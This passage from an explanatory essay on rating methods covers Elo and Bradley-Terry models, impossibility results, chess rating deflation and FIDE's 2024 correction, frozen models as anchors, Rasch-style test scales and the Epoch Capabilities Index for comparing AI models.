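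The experiment is good evidence that the method resists copied prompts, but not of which model was best, because the judge was also the top-ranked contestant and Liu and colleagues caution that it may have favoured its own answers. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were merely similar. The model ratings also depended heavily on a small subset of prompts that separated the strongest models.

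Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers try to maximise a rating. When each new model was chosen for having the highest Elo rating, models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the initial prompts over-represented. When the equilibrium ratings were used instead, models kept improving at several skills. The simulation let models trade one skill for another freely, so it illustrates an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly real developers respond to it.

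Resistance to copied prompts is harder to justify than resistance to copied contestants. A second copy of a model adds no information about the other models, but a thousand users asking the same question may show what people want from a chatbot. Lanctot and colleagues reject invariance to copied tasks partly because it leaves the evaluator no way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues reply that without this invariance, anyone can manipulate voting methods by submitting many similar prompts. Limiting each user's contribution would prevent some of this manipulation while keeping the information about demand.

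### Requirements that cannot all hold

No method can make the order of every pair independent of the rest of the pool. Suppose a method ranks two contestants by their head-to-head record when they are the only two in the pool. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one of these three orders has to change when all three are in the pool.

A weaker requirement, independence of irrelevant matches, keeps the pool fixed and requires only that the order of A and B not depend on games in which neither plays. Ranking by total score meets this requirement, but it still reverses A and B when C leaves in the example at the start, because removing C also removes A's and B's games against C.

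Self-consistency is the condition that a contestant must rank higher than another if it has better results against equally strong opponents, or the same results against stronger ones. The method's own ranking determines who counts as strong. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, proves that no method satisfies both conditions on every schedule. The proof needs only four contestants and four games:

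- A draws with B and with D.
- B also draws with C.
- D beats C.

Suppose A drew with B and D, B drew with C, and D beat C. A and C faced the same opponents, B and D, and A did better, so A must rank above C. For the same reason, D must rank above B. If B ranked level with or above A, then A's two draws, against B and D, would have come against stronger opponents than B's two draws, against A and C. A would then have to rank above B, which is a contradiction, so A must rank above B. If C had beaten D instead, the same argument, with A and B swapped and C and D swapped, would put B above A. The order of A and B thus depends on the game between C and D.

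This dependence is reasonable, because the game between C and D is evidence about how hard A's and B's opponents were. Organisers can avoid the conflict in several ways, each at a price:

| Remedy | Requirement it keeps | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone equally often, ranked by total score | Both | No freedom to choose the schedule |
| Total score on any schedule | Independence | No credit for facing stronger opponents |
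| Bradley-Terry fit on any schedule | Self-consistency | Other contestants' games can change the order |

The Bradley-Terry fit is self-consistent because, if two contestants win equally often, the one with stronger opponents needs a higher strength to account for its wins. Csató also gives a partial remedy for groups such as one laboratory's variants. It applies to least squares, a simpler relative of the Bradley-Terry fit. If each outside model plays every variant equally often, games among the variants don't affect the order of the outside models, though the number of variants still can.

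Invariance to copies also conflicts with self-consistency, at least for methods that treat all contestants alike. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with one game per pair. By symmetry the three must tie, and if somebody adds a copy of C that draws with the original, invariance requires the tie to remain. But B now has two wins and a loss, while C has a win, a draw and a loss. Since all their opponents have the same rating, self-consistency requires B to rank above C. A rating method must either count B's second win as new evidence or ignore it, and the better choice depends on whether the added contestant really is a copy.

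Self-consistency also means that two competitors can be level in each half of a season but not over the whole season. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) gives an example. In the first half, A and C each draw with B and D. In the second, C beats A and B, and D draws with both of them. A and B are level in each half. Over the whole season, self-consistency puts B ahead, because B's first-half draw with C counts for more than A's with D now that C has turned out to be stronger than D.

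Csató compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in separate groups of data disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. So separate ratings for each round or category aren't enough to produce a self-consistent overall ranking. The organiser has to keep the individual results and fit them all at once.

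## How can ratings be compared when opponents change over time?

Suppose A beats B in 64% of games this year and again next year, so the gap between them is 100 points on both dates. The results would be the same whether neither had changed or both had improved by 300 points. A win probability depends only on the difference between two strengths, so adding the same amount to everyone's strength on one date changes no result on that date. This causes the common-drift problem, in which contests within a pool can't show whether the whole pool has improved.

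Rating models usually fix the scale by convention. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets every contestant's strength change over time but requires the strengths to add up to zero on every date. A contestant whose rating stays flat has therefore kept pace with the average, which may itself have risen or fallen. If a below-average contestant leaves, everyone else's rating falls, even though nobody plays any worse.

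To compare ratings across dates, we need more than the results from each date. We also need either a contestant that we know hasn't changed or a measure of performance from outside the contest. Without either, we have to assume something about how strengths change.

### Inflation and deflation in chess

Chess ratings inflate when a given rating, such as 2000, represents less strength than it used to, and deflate when it represents more. Under Elo's updating rule, if both players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses. Points therefore enter the pool mainly with new players and leave it with players who quit.

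If one player in a pool of 100 joins with a rating of 1000, improves to 1800 and retires, the extra 800 points come from the other 99 players. Their ratings end up about 8 points lower on average, although they play as well as ever. Many such careers cause deflation. Inflation occurs when players join with too high a rating, lose points to the others and quit. A higher K for young players also adds points, because a junior with a K of 40 gains twice as much from a win as an opponent with a K of 20 loses.

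Because of the common-drift problem, we need a measure independent of the ratings to tell which effect has prevailed. ChessBase's *The Elo ratings* uses the size of players' mistakes. Players rated around 2600 made smaller mistakes in later years, as did players at other ratings. The improvement extended beyond the opening, so better-memorised opening moves can't be the whole explanation. ChessBase concludes that a player in 2019 was stronger than a player with the same rating in 2000. The measure is imperfect because players now train with chess programs and may have learned to choose moves that the programs rate highly.

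Game results can reveal a different problem, which is that ratings have spread too far apart. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, compared predicted and actual scores over five years of games. Players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%, which corresponds to a real lead of only 131 points. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, real differences in strength were about 60% of the rated differences. Sonas suggests "downward expansion" as a more accurate name for this than "deflation".

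The problem had grown over time. Sonas looked at games in which players rated 2400 to 2799 faced opponents rated at least 412 points lower. The favourites scored more than 95% in 2010–11, 94.2% in 2016–17 and 92.1% in 2022–23.

Random error in the ratings would explain some of the shortfall. If real gaps between opponents have a standard deviation of 200 points, and rating errors add noise to those gaps with a standard deviation of 100 points, then real gaps average only 80% of the rated ones. But Sonas also found a systematic cause in the ratings given to new players. In 2010–13, players who started in the 1100s gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were too low. Players who started above 2000 lost points, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. From 2015 on, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199, where players gained points fastest,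 and too few newcomers started high enough to offset those gains. Each month's newcomers therefore took points from established players, who then took points from their own opponents.

### FIDE's correction

FIDE changed its rating rules on 1 March 2024. Every player rated below 2000 gained 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000, so 1000 became 1400 and 1500 became 1700. The lowest possible rating rose from 1000 to 1400. FIDE also began adding two fictitious draws against 1800-rated opponents to newcomers' results, which raises very low first ratings. It restored a rule that counts any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%.

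Sonas, who had proposed most of these changes, simulated what would have happened if FIDE had made them in January 2022. The correction removed about two-thirds of the favourites' shortfall over the next two years. Much of the rest remained because players rated 2000 or more kept their old ratings. The simulation reused games from a period when the problem was already known, so it couldn't show whether the ratings would spread apart again later.

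The first data after the change are hard to interpret. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, the chess blogger vladchess found that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and took this as a sign of continuing deflation. But about 3,500 players joined the list each month, and figures in the news report *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* imply that it had about 420,000 players. Newcomers rated 120 points below the average would lower it by about one point a month even if no one else's rating changed. Following the same players over time would be a better test, provided it allowed for young players improving and old ones declining.

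The common-drift problem also affects groups that seldom meet. If a country has many improving juniors who mostly play each other, their ratings stay too low until they play abroad. vladchess compared FIDE's list with another rating list and found that players in some countries, such as Sri Lanka, seemed underrated, while players in others, such as Denmark, seemed overrated. At a 2024 tournament in Spain, only one of about 20 Indian players rated under 2000 finished below their place on the starting list. This is one hand-picked event, but it shows how a group's ratings can stay far off until its members play outsiders.

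FIDE has also kept changing the rules. According to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, the 400-point rule stopped applying to players rated 2650 and above in October 2025. Top players' ratings from before and after that date are therefore on slightly different scales.

### Models in which strength changes

When players improve or decline, their recent results are better evidence of their present strength than old ones, and a larger K in Elo's rule gives the recent results more weight. If two players are evenly matched and one player's rating is wrong, each game with K at 32 removes about 4.6% of the error on average. But each game also moves the rating about 16 points up or down depending on who wins. A smaller K reduces this noise but makes the rating slower to follow real changes.

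The table shows the trade-off for a contestant who always meets evenly matched opponents with correct ratings.

| Method | Typical random error if strength is constant | Lag if strength rises by 1 point per game |
|---|---|---|
| Elo with K = 10 | 30 points | 69 points |
| Elo with K = 32 | 53 points | 22 points |
| One Bradley-Terry fit to the last 200 games | 25 points | about 100 points |

The lag also explains why a fast-improving junior is usually underrated, whatever the starting rating.

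Mark Glickman's Glicko system adjusts how far each player's rating moves after a game. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes a second number for each player, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is and shrinks as the player plays more games. It grows again while the player is inactive, because the player's strength may have changed. After t periods without a game, the new deviation is √(old deviation² + c²t), where c is the assumed amount of change per period. If c is 35, a deviation of 50 grows to 131 after 12 periods. Ratings with large deviations move further after each game. Results against players with large deviations also count for less, which limits how much an underrated newcomer can lower established players' ratings.

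Elo and Glicko don't revise past ratings when new results arrive. If A loses to an unknown newcomer in January and the newcomer turns out by June to be very strong, A doesn't get the January points back. Two later systems refit the whole history after new results, so June's games can change the estimate of how strong the newcomer was in January. Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating (2008) finds the most probable curve of ratings over time for every player at once. TrueSkill Through Time, developed at Microsoft Research, passes information forwards and backwards in time and also estimates the uncertainty at each point on a curve.

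Both systems assume that a player's strength moves in random steps that are as likely to go up as down. This assumption hides drift that all the players share. Suppose two players both improve by 50 points a year, and we have results only from their games against each other. The most probable explanation under the model is that neither of them changed. Now suppose a frozen chess program also competes, but the model allows its strength to change as easily as the players'. The results show that each player gained 50 points on the program. The model favors small steps, so its estimate is that the players improved by 17 points and the program got worse by 33. To recover the true 50 points, we have to hold the program's strength constant in the model.

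Some models also assume that newcomers have the same average strength in every era. This helps set the level of the scale, but it distorts the ratings if newcomers get better or worse over time, as they may well have in chess.

Dynamic Bradley-Terry models let ratings change over time. Ludwig Fahrmeir and Gerhard Tutz applied one to sports results in 1994, and *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) describes Glicko as built on Bayesian updates of the same model. Bong and colleagues assume only that win probabilities change smoothly. To rate contestants on a given date, they give more weight to results closer to that date and then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a team can have a rating even for a week when it didn't play. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (Karlé and Tyagi, 2021) also averages results from nearby dates but uses a different fitting method.

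Estimating strengths takes more data when they change over time. Eight times as many games reduce the error by a factor of about 2.8 if strengths are constant, but only halve it under Bong and colleagues' assumptions with a balanced schedule. The assumption that strength changes smoothly also fits AI models poorly. When a company replaces one model with another, the strength of its entry changes overnight, so it is better to enter the new version as a separate contestant.

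### Frozen models and the order of games

Once a language model's weights are fixed, its strength under fixed conditions doesn't change, so recent votes should count no more than older ones. Elo's rule gives recent votes more weight, so with K at 32, a frozen model's rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 53 points however many games it plays. A single Bradley-Terry fit counts all votes equally, and its standard error is 11 points after 1,000 even games and about 3.5 after 10,000.

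*Elo Uncovered*, by Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, is an early study of this problem. It simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, shuffled the results into different orders, and computed Elo ratings for each order. When one model won about 60% of comparisons or more, the ratings were stable. When the models were nearly equal, the weaker one often had the higher rating after a single order, especially with a large K. Random fluctuation in the ratings is large enough to explain this. A model that wins 55% of comparisons should lead by 35 points, but with K at 16 the gap fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of about 53, so the weaker model is ahead about a quarter of the time.

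Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders of the comparisons. This removes the effect of order, but it can't correct for an unlucky sample. If one model's true win rate against another is 51%, the weaker model will still win the majority of 1,000 comparisons about one time in four.

A very small K can also produce the wrong ranking. In one of the paper's simulations, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. All three models started at 1400. With K at 1, there were too few games for C's rating to fall as far as it should, and C finished above B even after averaging over 100 orderings of the games. With K at 16, the average ratings for A, B and C were 1526, 1341 and 1333, close to the correct values of 1530, 1339 and 1332.

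Fitting all the results at once is simpler. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chatbot Arena's developers used the Bradley-Terry model to do this, after showing that Elo ratings depended heavily on the order of the votes.

Later results are more mixed. Daynauth and colleagues compared four rating methods on 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes between 57 models. They took triples in which a majority preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, and checked whether each method's ranking kept that order. Bradley-Terry kept it for 77% of the triples and Elo for 68%. Elo was also the most sensitive to its settings. But Elo had the highest F1 score for predicting held-out votes, at 0.90, compared with 0.82 for Bradley-Terry.

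The F1 score combines the share of predicted wins that were correct with the share of actual wins that were predicted. It ignores correctly predicted losses, so always predicting that a strong model will win can produce a high score. GPT-4 Turbo won 12,288 votes in this data and lost 3,979, so always predicting a win for it would give an F1 score of 0.86, higher than the 0.82 that Daynauth and colleagues report for Bradley-Terry on that model. Their result is weak evidence that order-dependent updating predicts better. When Tang and colleagues scored predicted probabilities on Chatbot Arena votes, Elo did slightly worse than the best system that rates each model with one number.

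### Old models as anchors

An AI lab can store an old model and run it again years later, whereas today's chess champion can't play someone from 1990 as they were then. A stored model can serve as an anchor that solves the common-drift problem. Suppose this year's best model beats the anchor 64% of the time and next year's beats it 76% of the time. The best model has improved by 100 points, even if its rivals improved equally and its record against them is unchanged.

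This works only if the anchor is the same contestant on both dates. If a company withdraws a model from its service, outsiders without the weights can no longer run it. For judged answers to fixed prompts, evaluators can store the old model's answers in advance and compare new answers with them. They can't do this for games, because the anchor has to respond to new moves.

A company may also update a model without changing its name. If an anchor improves by 30 points and nobody notices, every other contestant appears to have become 30 points worse. Evaluators can look for such changes by replaying anchors against each other, but they would need about 2,100 games on each date to detect a 30-point change between two evenly matched anchors four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate. These games would not reveal a change if all the anchors improved equally.

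The conditions of the contest have to stay the same too. A model with a better prompt, a search tool or more time to think is a different contestant, as Jones's Hex agents were when they searched more positions before each move. Changing the judge also changes what a win means. Fixed test questions could also serve as anchors, and they avoid some of these difficulties but have other problems.

### When the anchor is too far away

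An anchor also becomes less useful as models improve. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a game provides about the gap between two contestants is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of them wins. An even game provides 0.25. At a gap of 800 points, the favourite wins 100 games in 101, and each game provides 0.0098, about one twenty-fifth as much. The favourite has a 37% chance of winning all of 100 games, in which case the fitted gap is infinite.

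Adding a contestant rated between two others can help measure a large gap between them. Suppose we can play N games in total to measure a gap of 800 points. A contestant at the midpoint splits it into two gaps of 400 points, with N/2 games for each. The errors in the two measurements add up, but each gap is much easier to measure.

| Route | Size of each link | Variance of the total gap (log-odds squared) | Standard error with 1,000 games |
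|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 800 points | 102/N | 55 points |
| One midpoint | 400 points | 48/N | 38 points |
| Two intermediate contestants | 267 points | 62/N | 43 points |
| Three intermediate contestants | 200 points | 88/N | 51 points |

One midpoint is best here because adding more would use up games faster than it would make each link easier to measure. In long chains, the most efficient link spans about 417 points, a gap at which the favourite wins 92% of games. An evaluator tracking progress over many years should therefore add a new anchor roughly every 400 points and have it play the previous one while both still run.

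These calculations assume additivity, and errors from any failure of that assumption carry through the chain. A 400-point link measured with 1,000 games has a standard error of 19 points. A chain of ten such links has a standard error of only about 60 points, because random errors partly cancel. But if some feature of the contest makes every link look 20 points too long, the total is wrong by 200 points, and more games won't fix it. The earlier example in which a coin flip decides half of all games has this problem. Direct games between distant contestants can show whether the chain is badly off, so some are worth playing even though each provides little information.

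Experiments with language models also show that a model much stronger or weaker than the others makes a poor anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 22 models and used each in turn as the only opponent for the others on 750 prompts, with an AI judge. They compared the resulting rankings with a ranking based on contests between every pair of models. Agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical order, ranged from 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the field, to 0.82 with o3, the strongest. Weak models were also poor anchors.

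As the anchor, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave hardly any information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. By this measure, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor. If one model wins 55% of the informative prompts against another, an evaluator using o3 as the anchor would need 1,372 prompts to show reliably that it is better, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mediocre model as the anchor. But a model that is mediocre today will be near the bottom after a few rounds of new releases, so a leaderboard that runs for years can't rely on any single anchor.

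### Ratings that rise in self-play

Chains are especially risky when each contestant has trained against the one before it. A program that learns by playing itself may find tricks that work against its own habits but few other opponents. Suppose each of ten successive versions beats its predecessor 60% of the time, a gain of about 70 points, but only 20 of those points carry over to other opponents. The chain would show an improvement of 700 points, while games against outside opponents would show 200.

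Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, is a well-known case. Its developers rated new networks from games against earlier ones, and these ratings rose much faster than the program's results against other chess engines. The new networks did beat the old ones, but adding up the rating gaps overstated how much stronger the program had become in general.

Self-play doesn't always inflate ratings. In Jones's Hex experiments, extra compute added at least as many points in games against a single top agent as in the ratings of the whole pool, so the pool ratings showed no sign of inflation. The top agent was trained by the same method as the others, though, and probably played somewhat like them, so a program with a different design would be a better check.

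### A benchmark with frozen anchors

*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, avoids several of these problems by design. Lin and Lensenmayer chose 20 anchors from nearly 200 models so that their win rates ran in fairly even steps from about 2% to 96%. The benchmark stores the anchors' translations of 70 texts and an AI judge's verdicts on how they compare. A new model translates the same texts, and the judge compares each translation with those of all 20 anchors. Rating a new model takes 1,400 judgments and costs about seven dollars.

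Each new model gets a separate Bradley-Terry fit, which combines its results with the anchors' stored results. The fit includes no other new models, so later entries can't change an existing score. Lin and Lensenmayer contrast this with Chatbot Arena, whose scores they say depend on the order of votes and are liable to drift. Vote order affects ratings under Elo's updating rule but not under the Bradley-Terry fit that the site adopted. Scores can still drift under that fit, because adding new models can change the ratings of old ones.

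Scores are comparable only if the set of anchors, the judge, its prompt and settings, and the program that computes the ratings all stay the same. The judge is probably the weakest point, because it is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that Google can change or withdraw. If that happened, the stored translations would still exist, but nobody could judge a new model under the old conditions. One remedy would be to have a new judge compare all the anchors again and to fit a new scale to the results, though this scale might order the anchors differently.

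The anchors also cover only a limited range, so ratings are less precise for models far above it. For a new model as strong as the best anchor, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the six strongest anchors provide about 92% of the information about its rating, while the other 14 take up 70% of the judgments. If the judgments were independent and the anchors' strengths were known exactly, the standard error of that rating would be about 22 points, compared with about 50 for a model 400 points stronger than the best anchor.

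The published score makes this harder to see, because Lin and Lensenmayer convert ratings to a scale from 0 to 10 that flattens at both ends. The two best anchors score 9.94 and 9.89, and that difference of 0.05 represents roughly 100 Elo points. In the middle of the scale, the difference of 0.45 between 5.12 and 4.67 represents only about 31. Much stronger models would all score close to 10, so evaluators who want to follow progress should use the underlying ratings and add stronger anchors before new models become too much stronger than the old ones.

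## Can fixed test questions stand in for opponents?

A stored test question can act as an anchor in the same way as a frozen model, and it is easier to keep. To treat it as an opponent, we count a correct answer as a win for the test-taker and a wrong answer as a win for the question. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published a model of this kind in 1960. It is the Bradley-Terry model with a question's difficulty, d, in place of an opponent's strength:

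P(A answers correctly) = a / (a + d)

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to rate models and test cases together. The paper applies it to six datasets covering vision, language and action, with 7 to 20 models or people on each. Models are never compared directly with each other, and neither are test cases, but both get ratings on one Elo scale.

### How the question drops out

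Suppose A and B both attempt a question, and exactly one of them gets it right. There are two ways this can happen:

only A is right: a/(a + d) × d/(b + d)

only B is right: d/(a + d) × b/(b + d)

Both expressions have the same denominators and a single d on top. Dividing the first by the second therefore leaves a/b, and the question has disappeared. If A has an ability of 4 and B an ability of 1, the odds that A was the one who got it right are 4 to 1 on every question:

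| Difficulty | A correct | B correct | Only A correct | Only B correct | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 16 | 20% | 5.9% | 18.8% | 4.7% | 4 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.99% | 0.25% | 0.99% | 0.25% | 4 to 1 |

Each question that only one of A and B solves is thus a game between them, which A wins with probability a/(a + b), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The game is fair because the question's difficulty favours neither side. Questions that both solve or both fail don't count. Suppose A alone solves 60 questions out of 500 and B alone solves 30. The odds are 2 to 1 in A's favour, so A leads by 120 points, with a standard error of about 39.

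Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It is objective because the comparison of two test-takers doesn't depend on which questions they took, and specific because it holds only for test-takers and questions that fit the model. We can also compare questions regardless of who attempted them, because if somebody solves exactly one of two questions, the odds that it was the easier one depend only on the two difficulties.

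The derivation assumes that A's and B's results are independent, given their abilities and the question's difficulty. Two models trained on the same data may violate this assumption, because they tend to have learned the same facts. On the first question in the table, A and B would both succeed 40% of the time if their results were independent. If they both succeeded 45% of the time, only A would be right in 35% of attempts and only B in 5%, and the odds in A's favor would be 7 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

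### Questions with different slopes

Some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. To allow for this, we can give each question a slope, α. Writing θ for the logarithm of a test-taker's ability and δ for the logarithm of the difficulty, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

When exactly one of A and B is right, the odds that it is A are now e^(α(θ_A − θ_B)), or (a/b)^α. The difficulty still cancels, but the slope α remains in the odds.

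| Slope of the question | Odds that it was A | A's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 120 points |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 241 points |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 482 points |

The choice of questions therefore changes the size of A's lead, although it doesn't change who is ahead as long as every slope is positive. An evaluator who knows the slopes can correct for them by dividing the log-odds by α. But the slopes have to be estimated from other test-takers' results, so the comparison between A and B again depends on the pool.

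When questions differ in slope, which of them is harder can also depend on the test-taker. Take two questions that a middling test-taker solves half the time, one with a slope of 1 and the other with a slope of 3. A test-taker one unit weaker solves 27% of questions like the first and 5% of questions like the second. A test-taker one unit stronger solves 73% and 95%, so the second question is harder than the first for the weaker test-taker but easier for the stronger one.

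Guessing causes a similar problem, because it can make a large difference in ability look small on hard multiple-choice questions. If everyone who doesn't know the answer has a one-in-four chance of guessing it, A's odds against B fall from 4 to 1 to 3.4 to 1 on the first question in the earlier table, and to 1.6 to 1 on the second.

Evaluators can discard the questions that don't fit the Rasch model, which keeps the contest fair but narrows the test, or they can keep those questions and estimate each question's slope.

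### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index takes the second approach, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give its equation:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope partly reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. Even if every question fitted the Rasch model with a slope of 1, a benchmark whose question difficulties had a standard deviation of 2 would have a slope of only about 0.65, because models would start to pass the easy questions at a much lower capability than the hard ones.

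Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that took several benchmarks link models that have none in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new one scores 50% on a hard benchmark, and neither took the other test. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one. If the hard benchmark's slope is 2 instead, the third model is only 1 unit below it, and the new model's lead is 3 units. When the slopes are unknown, linking two benchmarks takes at least two shared models with different capabilities.

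The slopes also leave the scale's unit undetermined, since doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues first gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units the two models were about 0.84 apart. With that gap, GPT-5's odds of success are 2.3 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and 67 times on one with a slope of 5.

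Claude Fable 5 had the highest value in Epoch AI's table from the start of September 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 had 161.6, so the order of the three is uncertain. The interval spans five and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. New results can also change the values of old models.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of them 100 times and estimated the yearly progress of the best models each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units, and most fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend is therefore fairly robust to losing some benchmarks, though we can infer less about how it would change with kinds of benchmarks that nobody has collected. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double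 its weight, which is the same problem that copied prompts cause.

### Predicting scores that the fit has not used

Ho and colleagues report a tenfold cross-validation, in which they fit nine-tenths of the scores and predict the rest. The 86.4% that Lewis cites comes from this test and corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. They don't state clearly that the figure describes the held-out scores, but other numbers in the same results suggest that it does. If they calculated their two penalised measures of fit in the usual way, the typical error on the scores used for fitting was only about 7 points, and one would expect an increase from 7 to 10 on new data.

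Some of that success comes from knowing which benchmarks are harder. Within a single benchmark, the index explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores when the benchmark had more than 25 scores, and 81% when it had more than 40. These figures appear to include scores used in the fit.

A more demanding check compares the index with an outside measure. The evaluation organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The index therefore helps predict performance beyond the benchmarks that went into it, at least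 on METR's software tasks.

### Is one dimension enough?

The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and its largest weights are all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general capability. The second is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing multi-step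 office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

The analysis required a complete table, so missing scores were filled in from the five most similar models. This probably makes benchmarks look more alike than they are and could hide smaller components.

Other evidence points to a strong common factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same category. But it warns that a wide range of release dates increases these correlations, because a model from 2025 outperforms one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

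Two abilities can correlate strongly across models just because both improve over time. Suppose models improve by one unit a year at both coding and vision, for unrelated reasons, and individual models scatter independently around each trend with a standard deviation of half a unit. The two abilities would correlate at 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but at only 0.25 among models released evenly over one year. High correlations across several years of models are therefore weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

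Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders seldom know what was in the training data.

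Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. A general factor derived from these correlations is a property of a group of test-takers. It can make one number a good summary of today's models even if no model contains a corresponding quantity. The summary could become worse if developers started to specialise.

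### The unevenness objection

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of ranking intelligences on a line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to list and weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

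They expect AI to stay uneven because its architecture and training differ so much from human brains and lives. A system may far exceed people at some tasks and make mistakes at others that hardly any person would make. In their view, a high score on an IQ test therefore doesn't show that a system has great general ability. One absurd failure doesn't rule it out either, just as people's susceptibility to optical illusions doesn't count against their intelligence.

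In Rasch terms, the objection is that no single order of difficulty applies to both people and machines. Counting objects may be easier than long calculations for a person and harder for a language model. If only one of the two solves a question, the odds that it was the person depend on the question, so specific objectivity fails. Giving each question its own slope wouldn't help, because if the slopes are positive, the more capable test-taker still has the better chance on every question.

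The objection is weaker for models with similar profiles. If one model is better than another at everything, any positive weights rank it higher, and only the size of its lead is arbitrary. When each model has its own strengths, the order depends on the weights. Suppose A leads B by 100 points in coding and trails by 60 in vision. With equal weights A is 20 points ahead, but if vision counts twice as much as coding, B is about 7 points ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. The benchmark correlations so far are mostly strong, but those benchmarks cover a small part of the goals and environments they have in mind.

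Epoch AI partly accounts for unevenness with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. The separate scores are more useful than the overall one for choosing a model for a particular job.

### Scales based on human success rates

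Scales built from AI results have another weakness, which is that the population of models keeps changing. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the world's human population as the reference instead. They rate questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge, attention and spatial reasoning. Each level should correspond to a fixed reduction in the share of people who would succeed:

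level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would answer correctly)

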